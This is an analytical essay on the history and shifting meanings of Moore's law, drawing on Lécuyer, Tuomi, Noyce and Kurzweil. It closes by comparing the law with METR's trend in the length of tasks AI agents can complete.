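Many engineers doubted in 1965 that chips were the future of electronics. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, many at IBM preferred hybrid circuits. To make a hybrid, workers mounted separately made transistors, each a tiny bare piece of silicon, on a ceramic plate already printed with wiring and resistors. They could discard bad transistors before mounting them, so the yield objection to chips did not apply to hybrids. IBM also had an investment to protect, because its new System/360 computers used hybrids.

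Texas Instruments backed integration, and in 1966 its head of research, Richard Petritz, published a version of Moore's plot with a slower rate of growth. Moore had plotted only Fairchild's chips, so a similar plot from a competitor is some evidence that the growth was not limited to one company, though the rate was already in dispute. Tuomi (2002) writes in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that many people in the field knew component counts were doubling regularly, and that Moore's original contribution was perhaps to combine this with an argument about cost.

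### The plot as a planning target

Moore used the plot to set targets at Fairchild and later at Intel. Such a plot helps a chip maker plan because a new chip takes years to develop. If the number of components doubles every year, a chip due in two years needs about four times as many components as today's best, and a manager can estimate how much finer its patterns and how much larger its die must be.

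Lécuyer argues that Moore designed the law as a tool to push his engineers, sell chips and beat other firms. Intel could not maintain the law's pace alone, because it depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry. They also established roadmaps, first for the United States and then internationally, which set the direction and pace of the industry's development.

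This account fits the marketing purpose of the 1965 article, but "designed" may overstate Moore's foresight. In 2005 he said he didn't think anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. A manager can use a trend line as a target inside his own company long before the rest of the industry takes notice of it, so the two accounts may describe different years.

### Who named it?

Moore credited the name to Carver Mead, an electrical engineering professor at Caltech. Laws (2015) writes in *Moore's Law@50* that Mead applied it to the projection Moore revised in 1975. The earliest printed use that Lécuyer found is in a March 1977 article by Lester Hogan, a former head of Fairchild. Harry Sello, who photographed the chips for Moore's 1967 talk, remembered the phrase being used at Fairchild in the 1960s.

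Sello was recalling events more than 40 years later, so his memory is weak evidence for a date. But colleagues could easily have used the phrase in conversation for years before anyone printed it. In that case, Mead spread the name outside the company but may not have been the first to use it.

### Noyce's graph

Noyce did more than anyone else to popularize the law. He wrote about chips for *Science* in March 1977 and for *Scientific American* that September. Both articles included Moore's 1975 graph of component counts, and in the second Noyce wrote that there had been no significant departure from "Moore's law".

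In his caption, Moore had described the chips on the graph as "complex integrated circuits". He had deliberately chosen ones close to the limit of what manufacturers could make. In *Science*, Noyce labelled the same points "circuit complexity versus time of introduction" without explaining how Moore had selected them. A reader would naturally have concluded that chips in general had been doubling in complexity for more than 15 years.

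Most chips were far below the line. Tuomi points out that when Moore plotted Intel's 1977 and 1978 products in his 1979 paper, most had a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of the components the line allowed. Moore called the line a limit in that paper, but Noyce's articles had already reached many more readers, and other writers widely copied the graphs from *Scientific American*.

### From cheap components to fast computers

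The claim itself changed too. The last column of this table shows how much growth each version implies over ten years.

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1 year | 1,024 times |
| Moore, 1975 (later rate) | Components on the most complex chips | 2 years | 32 times |
| Common from the 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months or 2 years | 102 or 32 times |
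| Common from the 1990s | Processor performance, or computing power at a fixed price | 18 months | 102 times |

People switched from counting components to counting transistors because chips changed. Chris Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum that many early chips had more resistors than transistors, while later MOS circuits consisted mostly of transistors. The choice still affects the count. A common type of memory chip stores each bit with one transistor and one capacitor, so a chip with 16,384 bits has about 33,000 components but only half as many transistors.

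The shift from the cheapest chip to the most complex one changed the meaning more. Intel's 8080 processor of the mid-1970s had 4,500 transistors, while the memory chip that Moore used to check his forecast had about 32,000 components. Both were commercial Intel products, and a reader can't tell from a forecast of the most complex chip which was more economical.

It also became unclear which year to assign to a chip. Moore's 1965 claim was about when a given complexity would become the cheapest, but a graph of the most complex chips can place a chip years before that point. Tuomi notes that 16-kilobit memory chips were available in 1976, but that a date based on the number shipped, which should better reflect when they were cheapest to make, might be 1983.

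A processor's performance is also distinct from its transistor count. Intel's first 486 processor, sold in 1989, ran 20 million instructions per second, and a 1991 version with the same number of transistors ran 41 million. The speed of a whole computer also depends on its memory, other devices and software.

### Where did 18 months come from?

Neither of Moore's papers gives a doubling time of 18 months. "I never said 18 months," Moore told an interviewer in 2000, as quoted by Tuomi. He said a colleague at Intel had arrived at the figure by combining the two-year doubling of transistors with the rise in clock frequency, the number of cycles a processor runs per second. Other accounts identify the colleague as David House, an Intel executive.

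Tuomi rejects this explanation because people were already quoting 18 months in the 1980s, when clock frequencies were rising slowly. But a slow rise is enough to produce that figure. If transistor counts double every 24 months and clock speeds double every 72, their product doubles every 18. Tuomi's data show desktop clock speeds rising about fourfold in the first decade, or doubling about every 60 months, which gives a combined doubling time of about 17 months.

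House's calculation was therefore possible in the 1980s, but the result is a poor measure of performance, which isn't simply the number of transistors multiplied by clock speed. Tuomi estimated that the number of instructions Intel's processors could execute per second doubled only about every three years.

Another possible source of the 18-month figure is Moore's 1983 target of quadrupling every three years, which is the same as doubling every 18 months. That matched the pace of the memory business, where each new generation of chips held four times as much as the last. According to IEEE Spectrum, memory chips doubled about every 18 months, while processors and other logic chips took about two years.

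Moore's denial is correct about his two famous forecasts but misleading about his career. He also said in a 1997 speech that processor performance would double every 18 to 24 months. I can't tell which route made the number popular, and both may have contributed. House's figure was for performance and Moore's target was for the chip, so anyone who heard both could easily have taken them for one law.

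Once the figure was established, people repeated it even beside data that contradicted it. Tuomi cites a graph in *Physics Today* in which the number of transistors doubles about every 26 months, although its caption says that the number quadruples every three years, which is equivalent to doubling every 18 months.

### Did the law cause the progress?

One common explanation is that the law was a self-fulfilling prophecy, which came true partly because people believed it. Robert Schaller, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the industry's roadmap, takes this view. If every chip maker expects its competitors to double component counts on schedule, each has to keep pace or lose customers, and equipment suppliers have to plan for the same schedule. Craig Barrett, a former chief executive of Intel, said in 2002 that the law was "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into", according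 to Laws.

Lécuyer's history also describes companies working to keep pace with the law, but gives Intel a much more deliberate role. Intel's leaders promoted the schedule and managed the roadmaps, and the company benefited from a pace that suited it. Lécuyer believes this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

The industry could not achieve any rate it chose just by believing in it, as the failure of Intel's CCD memories had shown. The roadmap also fits poorly with the idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. The 2001 edition defined the law as a doubling every 18 months, but Tuomi found that its near-term forecasts for processors assumed a doubling every three years, so companies that followed those forecasts were working to a schedule half as fast as the law they cited.

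There may also never have been a single law to fulfil. In IEEE Spectrum, Mack describes a succession of them. In the first, makers put more components on each chip, and in the second, they made each transistor smaller and cheaper even when the number on a chip did not rise. On this reading, the law stayed accurate for so long partly because people kept the name and changed the claim when the industry changed. The targets could still have been useful. The self-fulfilling account is much more convincing from the 1980s onward, when companies had fairly stable products to plan for, especially memory chips, than for the decade after the article.

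### Tuomi's criticism and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi went further than the historians and wrote of the law, "It never was valid." He tested the popular versions against data on Intel's processors and on computer prices. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.4 billion more transistors than the Pentium 4 had. Doubling every two years would have produced a total of about 52 million.

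Growth was also uneven. Tuomi estimated a doubling time of 22 months for the first decade, 33 months after the 386 processor appeared, and 54 months within the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Some increases had little to do with more complex processors. In 1998 Intel's Celeron grew from 7.5 million to 19 million transistors within a few months because Intel moved memory onto the same piece of silicon.

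Tuomi tested the version about price against estimates of how fast desktop computer prices fell after adjusting for quality. He concluded that prices had never halved as quickly as every 18 months. But he mistakenly calculated how long a quantity takes to double when it rises by a given percentage each year, and a price that falls by the same percentage halves sooner. If prices fall 41 per cent a year, a $1,000 computer costs $590 after one year and $348 after two. With Tuomi's halving time of 24 months, it would cost $500 after two years.

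| Years | Annual fall in price | Halving time, Tuomi | Halving time, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |

With the correction, these prices fell faster in the late 1990s than the popular version of Moore's law implied. From 1979 to 1999 they fell by about 25 per cent a year, or by half every 29 months, so Tuomi is still right about the long run. He also cites a rival estimate of only 17 per cent a year for 1995 to 2000. Economists had not settled how to measure improvement in computers, and the estimates depend heavily on the method.

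Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, replied to Tuomi in 2003. He argued mainly that computing was growing exponentially, whatever Moore had said and whatever the exact doubling time. Tuomi's data give Kurzweil some support. From the first microprocessor to the Pentium 4, the number of transistors doubled every 24 or 25 months on average, and the corrected figures show prices falling faster over time. Tuomi made the stronger case about the 18-month doubling time and the steadiness of the trend, but he did not show that rapid exponential growth was an illusion.

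### Moore's law in AI forecasting

Kurzweil had already extended the curve far beyond chips. His graph shows how much computation $1,000 could buy, from a machine used in the 1890 United States census through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to chips. On this measure, the doubling time gets shorter. Kurzweil used the trend, which he had to combine with an estimate of the human brain's processing power, to forecast when an affordable computer would match it. Such a computer would still need suitable software to be intelligent.

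Kurzweil brought cost back into the law in a different form. Moore's 1965 article described a number of components per circuit at which each component cost least, and that number rose as yields improved. Kurzweil's graph shows the best price for computation at each date, across technologies with quite different manufacturing problems, and has no such minimum. He explained the trend by arguing that people use each generation of technology to build the next, and that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits.

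More recent comparisons concern what AI systems can do. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, updated in March 2026, uses that name for a trend discovered by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The length of the coding tasks that the best systems could complete had been doubling every seven months and had passed 14 hours.

Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task, and the AI may take much less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first estimate how long a human expert takes on each task. For each AI system, they then fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the system succeeds half the time.

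The trend has since sped up. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Moore's first revision, by contrast, lengthened his doubling time from one year to two.

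Like Moore's second graph, the graph of AI time horizons plots the most capable products on a logarithmic scale and extends a straight line. But Moore could count components, and 64 of them are always twice as many as 32, whereas task length is an indirect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could make progress look too fast while systems pass through the range from 2 to 30 minutes. It cannot explain the growth since March 2025, when the horizon was already about an hour.

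METR's measure has no counterpart to Moore's first graph, which showed cost curves. A time horizon depends on the system's success rate and ignores the cost of running it. Someone could draw a similar curve for AI by plotting the cost per hour of successfully completed work against task length. Longer tasks would spread the cost of giving instructions and checking the result over more work, but the system would fail more often, much as larger chips did. If the curve had a lowest point, the task length there would be the equivalent of Moore's 50 components in 1965. The 50 per cent in METR's definition is a convention, and the most economical task length for an AI system could be much shorter or longer than its time horizon.
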